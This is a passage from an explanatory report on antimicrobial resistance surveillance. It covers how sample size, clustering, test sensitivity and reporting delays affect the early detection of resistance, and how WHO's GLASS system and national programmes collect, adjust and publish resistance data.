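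The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but resistant organisms tend to cluster in one field, one ward or one sexual network. As an extreme case, suppose 1% of the weeds in a region are resistant, and all of them grow in 2% of the fields, where they make up half the plants. A survey that takes one plant from each of 299 fields has a 95% chance of finding resistance. A survey that takes ten plants from each of 30 fields tests about as many plants, but it can find resistance only if it visits an affected field, which has a 45% chance of happening. To reach a 95% chance, it would have to visit 149 fields and test 1,490 plants. That may still be the cheaper plan if driving to fields costs more than testing plants.

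Clustering also makes estimates of prevalence less precise. *Sampling Strategies in Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring* compares strategies that sample different numbers of animals from each farm. For a drug that 41% of the *E. coli* isolates resisted, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.13 under one strategy and 0.22 under another. With independent samples, reducing the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.13 would take nearly three times as many samples.

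Samples from a single field are often very small. For *Resistance to post-emergent herbicides is becoming common for grass weeds*, researchers visited one or two fields on each of 87 randomly selected farms in New Zealand and took seed from up to ten plants per species. A sample of ten plants has a 95% chance of including a resistant one only if at least 26% of the weeds are resistant. The method works better for cross-pollinating species, but the researchers accepted that their prevalence figures would be too low.

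Imperfect tests increase the required sample size further. If a test detects only a share Se of resistant samples (its sensitivity), p × Se replaces p in the formula. With a sensitivity of 65%, detecting resistance at 1% takes 460 samples instead of 299. Some samples also give no result. Wohl and colleagues assume in their examples that one in five sequencing attempts fails. At that rate, a laboratory that needs 299 results would have to start with 374 samples.

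When resistance is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a test that wrongly reports 1% of susceptible samples as resistant would report about 30 false cases and 3 real ones among 2,995 samples. A programme therefore can't act on a positive result until a second test has confirmed it.

A biased sample can reduce the number of tests needed for detection. In the hypothetical clinic from the previous section, the drug fails in 80% of resistant infections and 10% of susceptible ones. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, about 0.8% of the treatment failures are resistant, so 376 cultures from failures give the same chance of finding resistance as 2,995 random ones. But the clinic has to treat about 3,700 patients to get 376 failures, so it saves laboratory work without finding the resistance any sooner. Wohl and colleagues describe a similar effect for a variant that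 produces more virus in each patient. The variant makes up 2% of infections but 2.7% of the usable samples, which cuts the number of sequences needed from 149 to 109. Estimating the true prevalence from a biased sample requires correcting for the bias.

A programme can also set its target as the number of cases a new resistance may cause before it is found. *Surveillance to maintain the sensitivity of genotype-based antibiotic resistance diagnostics* (Hicks, Kissler and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much testing this takes. If laboratories test a random share f of all cases, their chance of catching at least one of the first N resistant cases is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>. A 95% chance of detecting the resistance by the hundredth resistant case requires testing about 3% of all cases, and detecting it by the tenth requires testing 26%. The United States had 555,608 gonorrhoea cases in 2017,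 so testing 3% would have meant 16,669 tests.

Hicks and colleagues did the calculation for DNA tests that guide treatment, which need regular checks by culture to stay reliable. They found that known markers became less predictive over the years in several collections of bacteria. One mutation in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, for example, identified a shrinking share of the ciprofloxacin-resistant isolates as a different resistance gene spread.

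### Why proving a rise takes more samples

One confirmed isolate proves that resistance is present. To show that it is becoming more common, a programme has to distinguish two proportions that both contain random error. Wohl and colleagues calculated that 29 samples are enough to find one case at a prevalence of 10%, but measuring that prevalence to within a quarter of its value takes 554. To have an 80% chance of showing that a rise from 1% to 2% between two years is statistically significant, a programme needs about 2,300 samples in each year.

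In its *Technical specifications on harmonised monitoring of antimicrobial resistance*, the European Food Safety Authority simulated how sample size affects the detection of trends in national monitoring of farm animals. With 170 isolates at each of three successive samplings, a programme would detect a fall of 10 percentage points from 80% resistance about 80% of the time, and one from 40% about 72% of the time. For changes of 1 or 2 points, even 300 isolates would detect the change only about 13% of the time, and no practical sample size was adequate. The simulated trends were falling, but small rises are about as hard to detect.

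A new resistance that climbs from 0.1% to 2% would therefore look like random variation in most national trend data. This is a strong argument for early warning systems that act on a single confirmed detection. According to the antibiogram guidance, small hospitals often make the opposite error and treat changes that chance could easily explain as meaningful.

### From prevalence to time

Converting these sample sizes into dates requires an assumption about how fast resistance spreads. A common one is logistic growth, in which the odds of resistance (the number of resistant infections for each susceptible one) rise by the same factor every year. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below assumes that the odds start at one to a million and double each year. After t years the odds are 2<sup>t</sup>/1,000,000, and the prevalence is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

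| Prevalence | Years until resistance reaches it | Random samples for a 95% chance of a find | Years left before 5% | Years left before 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 2,995 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| 1% | 13.3 | 299 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 15.7 | 59 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 18.7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

For most of the first ten years, resistant infections are very rare. Detection at 0.1% may still allow containment patient by patient, and it leaves nearly six years before resistance reaches 5%, the level at which WHO's guidance for gonorrhoea calls for a different treatment. Detection at 1% probably comes too late for containment in a large population, but it leaves more than two years to secure supplies of a replacement drug and teach laboratories to test for it. At 5%, prescribers have three years before almost a third of infections are resistant. At 30%, nine samples would be enough to detect resistance,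 but by then doctors would probably have noticed the treatment failures themselves.

Doubling the number of samples detects resistance about one doubling time earlier, which here is a year. Going from 59 samples to 2,995, a 51-fold increase, gains 5.7 years. The first year gained requires 59 extra samples, and the last requires about 1,500.

A programme that samples continually gets many chances to find a resistance, so it does better than a single survey of the same size. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues, in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, tested a rule of thumb for the prevalence at which such a programme first discovers a spreading disease. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, use a version that allows for imperfect tests. In this version, a programme can be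 95% sure of a find by the time the prevalence reaches

q = 3.0 × r × e<sup>rλ</sup> / (Se × N),

where r is the yearly growth rate (0.69 if resistance doubles each year), N is the number of samples a year, and λ is the detection lag, the time in years before a test can recognise a new infection. With 299 samples a year, a perfect test and no lag, q is 0.7%, and the average prevalence at the first find is 0.23%.

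The detection lag matters mainly when spread is fast. A two-month lag raises q by 12% if prevalence doubles every year, but quadruples it if prevalence doubles every month. Mastin and colleagues applied their method to *Phytophthora ramorum*, which infects rhododendrons and larches. They compared a £16 field test that can detect infection after three days with a £10 visual inspection that can detect it after 14 days. The disease spreads slowly, and in the available data the inspectors were also more sensitive (65% against 53%), so surveillance with the faster test would have cost 1.9 times as much for the same result.

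A yearly doubling is within the range estimated for resistant gonorrhoea. Fingerhuth, Bonhoeffer and colleagues (2016), in *Antibiotic-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae Spread Faster with More Treatment, Not More Sexual Partners*, fitted logistic curves to surveillance data from the United States and from England and Wales. They found an average doubling time of 16 months in heterosexual men and 6 months in men who have sex with men. The individual rates ranged from 0.24 to 2.38 a year, which correspond to doubling times of nearly three years and about three and a half months. The climb from 0.1% to 5% would take 16 years at the slowest rate and about 20 months at the fastest. However, these estimates cover only two drugs and only resistance that had spread successfully.

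The rate at which resistance grows also changes when doctors change what they prescribe. *Projecting the development of antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* estimates that ciprofloxacin resistance rose from 3.7% in 2000 to 22% in 2018 among heterosexual patients in England and Wales. The odds of resistance doubled only about every six years over that period, but doctors had largely stopped prescribing the drug by the end of it. The speed can also vary widely between drugs. *Evaluating spatially adaptive guidelines for the treatment of gonorrhea* notes that resistance to sulfonamides emerged and spread within a few years, while resistance to penicillin took about 30 years.

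The starting odds are just as uncertain. If they were one in 100,000, every date in the table would come 3.3 years earlier. Even those odds may be too low for some weeds. One of the 685 old blackgrass specimens described earlier carried a resistance mutation, a frequency that the example reaches only after ten and a half years. Herbicides can also select for resistance much faster than antibiotics do. In the invented field at the start of the report, resistance passed 5% by the second spraying, so a yearly survey might detect it only once before then.

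### The parts of the delay

In the example, resistance takes ten years or more to become prevalent enough to detect, and only more samples or better-chosen ones can shorten that wait. The rest of the delay comes from sampling, testing, confirmation, reporting and publication, which usually take weeks or months. A programme can often shorten these steps without taking more samples.

If a programme samples once a year, resistance that becomes detectable just after one round can't be detected until the next, almost a year later. Growing and testing a bacterium takes a few days, and the whole-plant test for weeds takes one to two months. Laboratories can add to the delay by holding isolates to test in batches. Hicks and colleagues' point about batching implies that quarterly batches can delay testing by up to three months.

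Confirmation takes time because the isolate has to go to a reference laboratory for repeat testing. Reporting after confirmation can be quick. Iera and colleagues describe CARAlert, Australia's alert system for critical resistances, in which laboratories submit data within seven days of confirmation and health authorities receive a weekly summary. The authorities should therefore hear of a case within about two weeks of its confirmation.

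Routine reporting is much slower. *A step forward in antibiotic use and resistance monitoring* describes a pilot of quarterly reporting in 11 European countries, in which only 5 of 17 institutions submitted their data within three months of the end of the quarter and 4 took more than six. *Quality Assessment of an Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance System* examined nine sites in one province of Nepal in 2019–2020. Two sent their data by the middle of the following month, three were late by an average of 175 days, and four didn't report. None of those four had staff assigned to the data, and two had no computer. A follow-up, *Has Data Quality of an Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance System in a Province*, found that two more sites had since begun to report, with median delays of 31 and 117 days. Data staff and computers might have reduced delays at these sites more than better laboratory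 equipment would have.

Publication adds the final delay. CARAlert (2026) released its annual report for 2025 in May 2026, so a case from January 2025 appeared in it about 16 months later, although the authorities would have known about the case long before. International reports take longer. In November 2020, WHO's latest GLASS report contained data from 2018, and *Will coronavirus disease (COVID-19) have an impact on antimicrobial resistance?* noted that the main networks had no data recent enough to answer the question in its title.

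These delays make published figures too low when resistance is rising. If the odds of resistance double every year and a figure is 18 months old, a published prevalence of 2% means the current prevalence is about 5.5%. If the odds double every six months, it is about 14%.

### A simulated outbreak in remote Australia

Hui, Ryder and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the Benefits of Molecular Testing for Gonorrhoea Antibiotic Resistance Surveillance*, simulated the delay from the first resistant case to an official alert. They modelled remote Indigenous communities in Australia, where penicillin still cured most gonorrhoea, although the strains common in the cities were resistant to it. Clinics in these communities diagnosed 50–90% of infections with nucleic acid (DNA or RNA) tests, mainly because samples had to travel far. These tests leave no bacteria to culture.

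The model simulated 5,000 sexually active people aged 15 to 35, with 4,000 in a regional centre and 250 in each of four small communities. It tracked their partnerships, travel, infections and treatment day by day. About 7–8% had gonorrhoea at any time, all of it treatable at first. Visitors or returning residents then brought in a resistant strain about once a year. Hui and colleagues adjusted the model until resistance spread about as fast as ciprofloxacin resistance did in Australia between 2002 and 2008.

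An alert went off when more than 10 of the last 200 infections with a known resistance result were resistant. The researchers ran the model 1,000 times for each of six testing arrangements. Three relied on culture and used the shares of infections that laboratories could culture in three Australian regions. The other three added a molecular resistance test that needs no living bacteria. The table gives the median results.

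| Infections with a resistance result | True prevalence at the alert | Months from first importation to alert | Months from 5% prevalence to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, culture only | 17.8% | 68.8 | 36.5 |
| 22%, culture only | 12.5% | 58.9 | 26.2 |
| 30% of men and 50% of women, culture only | 8.2% | 43.1 | 11.7 |
| 50%, with molecular test | 6.8% | 34.3 | 6.0 |
| 75%, with molecular test | 6.2% | 30.4 | 4.2 |
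| 100%, with molecular test | 5.8% | 34.4 | 3.4 |

With culture alone, the alert came 43 to 69 months after the first importation, when 8–18% of infections were already resistant. With the fewest cultures, the prevalence of resistance at the alert was above 31% in a quarter of the runs. With a molecular result for every infection, the alert came about three months after prevalence reached 5%, at least eight months sooner than with culture alone. Molecular results for half of the infections provided most of this gain, and extending them to all infections shortened the delay after the 5% mark by less than three months.

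The alert rule largely explains the long delays. The model's clinics treated roughly 135 infections a year, so at a culture rate of 17%, collecting 200 results would take seven to nine years. Results from before the resistant strain spread therefore stayed in the count and diluted the new ones. With a result for every infection, collecting 200 would take about a year and a half. A shorter window, such as the last 50 results, would respond faster but give more false alarms. Even with 200 results, the rule sometimes triggered an alert too early. At a true prevalence of 3%, more than 10 of 200 results are resistant about 4% of the time, and the programme checks again after every new result.

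Resistance also started at a higher prevalence because the population was so small. With 350 to 400 infections at any time, a single imported resistant case makes up about 0.3% of infections, so prevalence has to double only about four times to reach 5%. Fingerhuth and colleagues used a different model and found that, in a general heterosexual population, resistance took a median of up to 4.5 years to reach 5% after the first resistant infection. In men who have sex with men, the median was at most 1.7 years.

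Hui and colleagues call many aspects of their study hypothetical, since resistant gonorrhoea was still rare in these communities. They assumed a rate of one importation a year and modelled only one resistant strain, which the molecular test always recognised. Because the test may miss some real strains, they advise keeping culture alongside it. Testing more infections should also lead to earlier alerts elsewhere, but the number of months gained depends on the setting.

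### Genomic and wastewater surveillance

A laboratory can look for far more kinds of resistance by sequencing than by testing for one gene. In metagenomics, it sequences DNA from all the organisms in a sample and looks for known resistance genes, including genes in species that nobody would have cultured. Apenteng, Aarestrup and Vigre (2023), in *Modelling the effectiveness of surveillance based on metagenomics*, simulated whether this would speed up detection in Danish pigs. Each month the simulated programme pooled faeces from 5, 20, 50 or 100 animals. The budget was fixed, so pooling more animals left less money for sequencing.

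It took 19–33 months to detect a new gene that started on a few farms and reached almost all of them within five years. An increase of 5% a year in a gene that was already present took 33–64 months to detect. Overall, metagenomics was neither clearly faster nor slower than culture, but it had the advantage of covering all known resistance genes in one procedure.

More sequencing couldn't make up for sampling too few animals. With five animals a month, more than 90% of the error came from which pigs happened to be in the pool. Pools of 50 or 100 cut the total error to about a third, even with less sequencing per sample. Small pools also produced many false alarms. For a rare gene, most simulations with five animals gave more than 20 false alarms in ten years without any real change. These false alarms made small pools seem to detect increases quickly, because some happened to come soon after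 a real increase had begun.

Wastewater testing avoids the problem of having too few individuals to test, since one sample can contain bacteria from a whole hospital or town. *Integrated Analyses of Longitudinal Trends of Antibiotic-Resistant Bacteria in Wastewater* points out that it also includes people who carry resistant bacteria without being ill, whom clinical data miss. But the resistant bacteria may be only a tiny fraction of what is in the sewer. In *Metagenomic analysis after selective culture enrichment of hospital and community wastewater*, researchers first grew the sample's bacteria under conditions that favour resistant ones, especially with the antibiotic meropenem. This helped them find clinically important genes even with less sequencing.

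Morley, Philipson and colleagues (2026), in *Upstream with the Paddle*, measured a lead time in a US military hospital. They sampled wastewater three times a week at eight points between October 2024 and April 2025. They alerted the hospital when enterococci resistant to vancomycin, an important hospital antibiotic, spiked in wastewater from the building with the cancer ward. A week later, the first of two cancer patients on the ward tested positive. Sequencing confirmed that the two cases belonged to one cluster.

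A week's warning is useful on a ward full of patients with weak immune systems. But this was one cluster of a well-known resistance, and the conference abstract doesn't give the number of spikes that were not followed by an infection, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The suspected source was a patient who had arrived from a nursing home earlier that month, and a swab on admission might have found the bacteria just as early. Several of the researchers worked for Ginkgo, a biotechnology company with a biosecurity business.

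Balcázar (2025), in *Could wastewater-based surveillance be key to combating antimicrobial resistance?*, argues that wastewater could reveal resistance genes before they affect patients, but that this would require common protocols and steady funding. Another difficulty is that many of these genes are already widespread. Warren, VanDerslice and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Detection Methods for Wastewater Surveillance of Antimicrobial-Resistant Bacteria*, tested wastewater from long-term care facilities over 16 months for five types of gene that defeat carbapenems, and routinely found three of them. At such facilities, finding one of these three isn't enough to raise an alarm, and the programme would have to decide how large an increase over the usual level justifies testing the residents.

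## WHO GLASS and what pooled national data can show

A wastewater programme can sample one hospital several times a week, whereas GLASS collects figures once a year from countries that together hold more than 70% of the world's population. WHO's aims for GLASS include following global trends, informing the list of essential medicines and detecting emerging resistance. Its design is far better suited to following trends than to detecting anything new.

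### From a hospital laboratory to WHO

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with signs of a bloodstream infection. A doctor takes blood, and the laboratory grows *E. coli* from it and tests the isolate against several antibiotics. For each drug, the laboratory uses current breakpoints to class the isolate as resistant (R), susceptible (S) or I, an in-between category that European and American standards define differently. The hospital records the result with the patient's age and sex, the specimen type, the dates of admission and sampling, and whether the patient was staying overnight. The admission details help separate infections caught in hospital from those caught outside.

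The hospital sends its records to the national coordinating centre, usually a public health institute or a department of the health ministry. A national reference laboratory oversees testing quality and investigates unusual results before the authorities receive them. The coordinating centre merges the files from all sites, checks them, removes duplicates, encrypts patient identifiers and adds up the results.

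The standard submission to WHO is a table of counts called the RIS file. Each line covers one combination of species, specimen, antibiotic, sex, age group and origin of infection. A hypothetical line might list 12 isolates resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime, 1 in the I category and 37 susceptible, all from women in one age group who caught *E. coli* bloodstream infections outside hospital. Countries can also submit the sample-based data described earlier in a second file, which gives the number of patients tested, including those whose samples grew nothing.

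Adding up the results loses much of the information needed for early warning. The counts don't include MICs, so in the earlier invented table WHO would have seen only the 0.1% of isolates above the breakpoint and missed the much larger rise below it. The counts cover a whole year, so they can't show a rise that began in October. They also cover each antibiotic separately. If 20% of isolates resist one drug and 20% resist another, the share that resists both could be anything from 0 to 20%.

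Since 2023, countries have been able to send anonymous records of individual patients, with sampling dates and MICs, which would solve all three problems. WHO also recommends that countries keep the MICs in their national databases even if they send only counts.

GLASS counts only the first result per patient, species and specimen type in each reporting period, normally a year. Doctors retest patients with resistant infections more often than others, so counting every isolate would overstate resistance. If a patient's blood grows *E. coli* twice, GLASS counts it once, but it counts *E. coli* from blood and urine separately. It also counts a second infection if the first began in hospital and the second in the community.

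The rule applies even if the two isolates differ in resistance. If a patient's first isolate is susceptible in March and the bacteria become resistant during treatment, WHO receives a report of one susceptible infection. Keeping the most resistant isolate instead, as Morel and colleagues' panel suggested, would record the new resistance.

Another rule applies when a country reports resistance to a class of antibiotics, such as the carbapenems. Each isolate gets its most resistant result among the drugs tested in that class, so one that is intermediate to imipenem and resistant to meropenem counts as carbapenem-resistant. Countries that test more drugs can therefore report more resistance. If 10% of isolates resist each of two drugs and 5% resist both, a country that tests both drugs reports 15% resistance, compared with 10% if it tests only one. WHO advises caution with this rule because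 it can overstate resistance in some classes.

### How the model adjusts the figures

Two countries with the same level of resistance can report different percentages because they test different patients. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) corrects for some of these differences with a statistical model. The model is Bayesian and allows resistance to vary with age and sex, as Gwen Knight explains in *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report*, a commentary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

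A country's reported resistance depends partly on the ages of the patients it samples. Suppose that in each of two countries, 10% of infections in people under 65 and 30% of infections in older people are resistant. The first country takes 80% of its isolates from older patients and reports 26% resistance. The second takes 20% from older patients and reports 14%. If an analyst gives both age groups equal weight, the rate is 20% in both countries. This is the basic idea of age standardisation, which WHO's model applies to many countries and groups at once.

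A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as the data come in. It produces an estimate with a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right. But if hospitals choose their patients in a way that the model doesn't capture, the true value can easily lie outside a narrow interval.

The model also includes surveillance coverage, the number of isolates that a country reports relative to its population. According to Knight, it estimates how resistance varies with coverage and uses that relationship to predict resistance at higher coverage. For example, if the odds of resistance halved with each tenfold increase in coverage, a country that reports 50% resistance at 20 tested infections per million people would have a predicted resistance of 33% at 200 per million.

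The lower figure is better if the country reports 50% because it tests mainly its sickest patients. But if half of its infections really are resistant, the adjustment makes the estimate worse. The model can't distinguish these cases by the association alone, which looks the same in both. Knight welcomes the attempt but says it captures the bias only "somewhat", and hopes WHO will release more of the underlying results.

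### What the 2025 edition contains

The 2025 GLASS report draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. A total of 104 countries and territories reported data for 2023, up from 25 for 2016. WHO used the data to estimate resistance for 93 combinations of infection type, pathogen and antibiotic, covering four infection types, eight pathogens and 22 antibiotics.

Participation in GLASS is uneven. Ten of the 11 countries in WHO's South-East Asia Region reported data for 2023, but only 7 of the 35 in the Americas did. Large parts of sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia and Latin America supply little or no data, so resistance that emerges there may go unrecorded until it reaches a country with better laboratories.

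Of the 104 countries that reported, 48 (46.2%) said they had all the core components that WHO recommends, including laboratory quality assurance and international testing standards. The global score for data completeness was 53.8%. Dawn's *AMR data*, a Pakistani newspaper article, describes the four areas the score is based on: how far a country has built its surveillance system, how well that system covers the population, how much data it has on the four infections, and whether laboratory results include patient details. Pakistan's data were complete for infection types and patient details but weak on national coverage. A country can therefore have complete records for the patients it tests but little information about the rest of its population.

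WHO's most widely quoted finding is that about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. The figure appears to come from the median across the 93 combinations, which was 17.2%. The median counts a rare combination as much as a common one, so it isn't the same as the share of patients with a resistant infection. Doctors need the resistance rate for a particular drug, and the median is a poor guide to it. For gonorrhoea, the median is about 0.8% because resistance to four of the six drugs is below 1%, yet 75% of infections are resistant to ciprofloxacin.

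WHO estimated trends from 2018 to 2023 for 16 of the combinations and found resistance rising in over 40% of them. The table shows four, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. The first three concern bloodstream infections. The annual changes are relative, so a rise of 10% would take resistance from 20% to 22%.

| Pathogen and drug | Global resistance in 2023 | Change per year, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
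| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, imipenem | 16.7% (13.9 to 19.9) | +15.3% (12.7 to 18.1) |
| *E. coli*, imipenem | 2.4% (1.8 to 3.3) | +12.5% (9.4 to 15.8) |
| *S. aureus*, methicillin | 27.1% (23.5 to 31.0) | −2.5% (−4.5 to −0.5) |
| Gonorrhoea, ceftriaxone | 0.3% (0.1 to 0.6) | −3.2% (−33.9 to 39.2) |

Resistance to imipenem, a carbapenem, is rising by 15.3% a year in *K. pneumoniae*. At that rate it doubles in about five years, which implies that it was around 8% in 2018. In *E. coli*, the estimated rate implies a rise from about 1.3% to 2.4%. Few national programmes test enough samples to establish such a small change on their own, which is the best argument for pooling data. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not correct for hospitals testing the wrong patients.

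Pooled national data aren't enough to show whether gonorrhoea is becoming more resistant to ceftriaxone. Ceftriaxone is among the most important drugs to watch because it is the last one that still works well enough against gonorrhoea for doctors to prescribe it before they have a test result. The interval around the estimated trend is so wide that resistance could be doubling every two years or halving every 20 months. WHO calls the trend stable while noting that data are limited, but "unknown" would be a better description.

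### Why resistance looks worse where testing is scarce

Countries that test less tend to report more resistance. Across 95 countries, WHO compared median resistance in bloodstream infections with the number of infections with test results per million people. The correlation was −0.74, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. In a straight-line fit, testing coverage would account for about 55% of the variation in median resistance between countries.

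Resistance may really be worse in these countries. A health system that can't afford laboratories often can't afford good infection control either. Without test results, its doctors have to guess which drug will work, and WHO reports that they often prescribe carbapenems and other broad-spectrum antibiotics as a precaution, which selects for more resistance. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 1.3% of clinical laboratories are designated for bacteriology, and 18% of those have automated equipment for susceptibility testing.

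The other explanation is biased sampling, because most results in countries with few laboratories come from large referral hospitals. WHO's regional medians are 9.1% for the Western Pacific and 31.1% for South-East Asia. In the earlier example, selective testing produced a gap of about that size with no difference in the bacteria.

WHO also reviewed the published literature and found resistance levels that were often even higher than those in GLASS. This doesn't necessarily confirm the high GLASS figures, because WHO suspects that the studies relied on referral hospitals, and Knight also thinks that they share the same biases. Resistance is similarly correlated (−0.77) with an index of access to essential health services, but this doesn't settle the question either, because countries with poor access to care would be expected both to test fewer people and to have more resistance.

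Both explanations are probably partly true, but GLASS data alone cannot show how much each contributes to the correlation. The national surveys described earlier could help, because they test every patient who meets a written definition. If a survey in a low-coverage country found 25% resistance where routine data gave 50%, the difference would directly measure the bias.

A ministry that accepts an inflated resistance figure may tell doctors to use last-resort drugs on patients who don't need them, and so speed up resistance to those drugs. If it dismisses a correct figure as biased, patients get drugs that won't cure them.

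### Why rising trends are harder to dismiss

Knight argues that trends in reported resistance are more convincing than levels. As a country tests more people, it should reach more patients with ordinary infections, which enlarges the denominator and reduces the bias towards severe and resistant cases. Better surveillance should therefore lower reported resistance, so if reported resistance rises anyway, the bacteria have probably changed.

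In the same example, the laboratory tested 80 of 100 resistant infections and 180 of 900 susceptible ones, and reported 31% resistance. If it expands testing to 90 of the resistant infections and 540 of the susceptible ones, it reports 14%, even though true resistance is still 10%. The reported figure would stay at 31% only if true resistance rose to about 23%. A flat trend during an expansion of testing may therefore hide a real increase.

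WHO reports that the number of bloodstream infections with test results, relative to population, rose by a median of 20.0% a year (interval 13.4 to 26.8). Knight highlights imipenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae*, which rose fastest in the African Region, where testing had been scarce. WHO's model adjusts for testing coverage, so its estimates should already correct for part of the bias, but the direction of the remaining bias still supports her argument.

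The argument depends on which patients get the extra tests. If a country expands surveillance by adding intensive-care units, the new patients are more likely to have resistant infections than the old ones, and reported resistance rises even if actual resistance hasn't. Knight makes a related exception for hospitals that are particularly worried about one resistant strain, since they may look for it specifically. A simple global average could also rise because countries with more resistance joined the system. The carbapenem trends are more persuasive than the levels in individual countries, but they would be stronger evidence if WHO also showed them for a fixed set of hospitals that reported every year.

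### How late the figures arrive

WHO published the 2025 report on 13 October 2025, about 21 months after the end of 2023, the last year it covers. The result of a blood test taken in January 2023 was therefore published 33 months later. Such delays are normal for GLASS. WHO's *Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) Report 2021* (2021) contains data for 2019, which countries submitted in 2020.

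The manual describes an annual report, but by November 2026 no newer global figures seem to have appeared. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026), an agency story from a 16 November briefing by WHO officials, still gives the 2023 result as the latest. If imipenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae* kept rising at the same rate, it would have risen from the published 16.7% to about 23% when the report came out and about 27% by the briefing.

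Pooled national data are current enough for some decisions. A company choosing which bacteria to develop an antibiotic against has to think a decade ahead, so a two-year-old trend is still useful to it. WHO can also revise its list of essential medicines in response to resistance that doubles every five years. But a hospital can't use the figures to contain an outbreak, and it needs local data to guide prescribing because resistance varies by region. Imipenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae*, for example, is 41.2% in the South-East Asia Region, two and a half times the global figure.

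Faster publication alone wouldn't turn GLASS into an early warning system. WHO recommends collecting data over a full year partly to reduce the influence of outbreaks on the percentages, but outbreaks are what early warning is meant to find. The basic counts also don't identify how the bacteria resist a drug, so if five isolates in a country carry a new carbapenem-resistance gene, GLASS can't distinguish them from the hundreds that carry familiar ones unless the country also sends the optional molecular results.

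### GLASS-EAR: a separate channel for new resistance

WHO built GLASS-EAR (Emerging Antimicrobial Resistance Reporting) to fill this gap. It is a secure part of the GLASS website, open to all member states, including those that don't take part in GLASS, and to research institutions, surveillance networks and WHO collaborating centres. National contacts for the International Health Regulations, under which countries notify WHO of serious health events, also use it.

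A national reference laboratory must first confirm the finding. WHO's *GLASS-EAR Simulation Exercise Report* (2017) describes a trial held from 16 to 30 November 2017, before the launch. The trial tested how users report and share data. It left most of the risk assessment, the harder task of judging whether a report deserves a response, to another exercise planned for 2018. WHO published a user guide, *Emerging antimicrobial resistance reporting* (2018), in August 2018.

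The 2021 GLASS report states that the GLASS-EAR team dealt with nine new events in 2020 and followed up two from 2019. Four of the nine involved *Candida auris*, a fungus that causes hospital outbreaks, and one of these was a country's first case. The others included a country's first detection of OXA-48 (an enzyme that breaks down carbapenems) in *E. coli* and *K. pneumoniae*, and a vancomycin-resistant *S. aureus* isolate.

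Only one of the nine reports came from a GLASS national contact. The other eight came through the International Health Regulations and WHO's own monitoring of outbreak signals, though WHO's text splits them five to three and its table splits them four to four. Seventy countries had sent resistance data to GLASS for that edition, so the routine network contributed very little to early warning that year.

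Neglect is not the only possible explanation. 2020 was the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many laboratories had other priorities, and some GLASS contacts may have passed their findings to colleagues who handled the International Health Regulations. The events did reach WHO, but its list doesn't give the dates of detection and notification, so it can't show how quickly they were reported. Nobody knows how many other events went unreported, though nine worldwide seems few for a category that includes any first detection in a country.

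### Laboratories and money

A country can't report a new resistance without a laboratory that can confirm it. In November 2026, WHO released the results of a self-assessment survey that 183 countries completed. Nigerian Tribune's *WHO warns of gaps in global fight against drug-resistant infections* (2026) explains that WHO and the international agencies for food, the environment and animal health have used this survey since 2016 to track national plans against resistance.

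The number of countries with a plan had risen from 79 in 2017 to 173. According to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026), only 22% said their plan was both funded and fully implemented. Just over half had systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance, and 36% had a national reference laboratory equipped for the selected bacteria and fungi. The target for 2030 is 80%. Since governments graded themselves, the true figures may well be lower.

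The Straits Times reports that WHO has responded with a collection of 73 laboratory procedures and a catalogue of the tests that each level of a health system should offer. These may help laboratories that already have staff and supplies, but many poorer countries have depended on foreign donors for both.

The Fleming Fund, a British government programme and one of the main donors, closed in 2025 after the government withdrew its funding (Fletcher, 2025, *One in Six Bacterial Infections Is Antibiotic Resistant*). It had supported resistance monitoring in 25 low- and middle-income countries in Africa and Asia and helped pay for WHO's 2023 manual.

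The closure could distort trends as well as leave gaps in coverage. If district hospitals stop testing and the big referral hospitals continue, the sample shifts back towards the sickest patients and reported resistance rises. Knight's argument holds only while testing expands, so a rise in these countries after 2025 would be weaker evidence of a real increase than an earlier rise. The 2025 report can't show these effects because its data end two years before the fund closed.

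## National monitoring programmes and alert systems

Countries that report to GLASS keep far more detailed records than they send to WHO. National records may show which hospital an isolate came from, when the patient arrived and how many antibiotics doctors in the area prescribe. Most programmes analyse these records for a yearly report. A few countries also search them for anything unusual and send out a warning within days or weeks.

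### What annual programmes can show

An annual reporting cycle leaves time to link different kinds of data. Denmark's DANMAP has tracked antibiotic use and resistance in farm animals, food and people since the mid-1990s. Suppose vets begin to use a drug heavily in pigs, and resistance to it rises in pigs in the second year, on pork in the third and in people in the fourth. That order suggests the resistance reached people through food, whereas a programme limited to hospitals would have recorded only the rise in people. The evidence would still be circumstantial, because resistance genes are often carried together and heavy use of one drug can select for resistance to another.

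England's annual report covers prescribing and resistance in people. The *ESPAUR report 2024 to 2025 extended summary* found that people in the most deprived areas were more likely to acquire a resistant infection than those in the least deprived areas. This pattern appears only when analysts compare many patients, so an alert about a single isolate could not reveal it. The same edition added private prescriptions to those from the National Health Service. This fills a gap, but if analysts added the new figures to the old total, antibiotic use would seem to jump in the first year.

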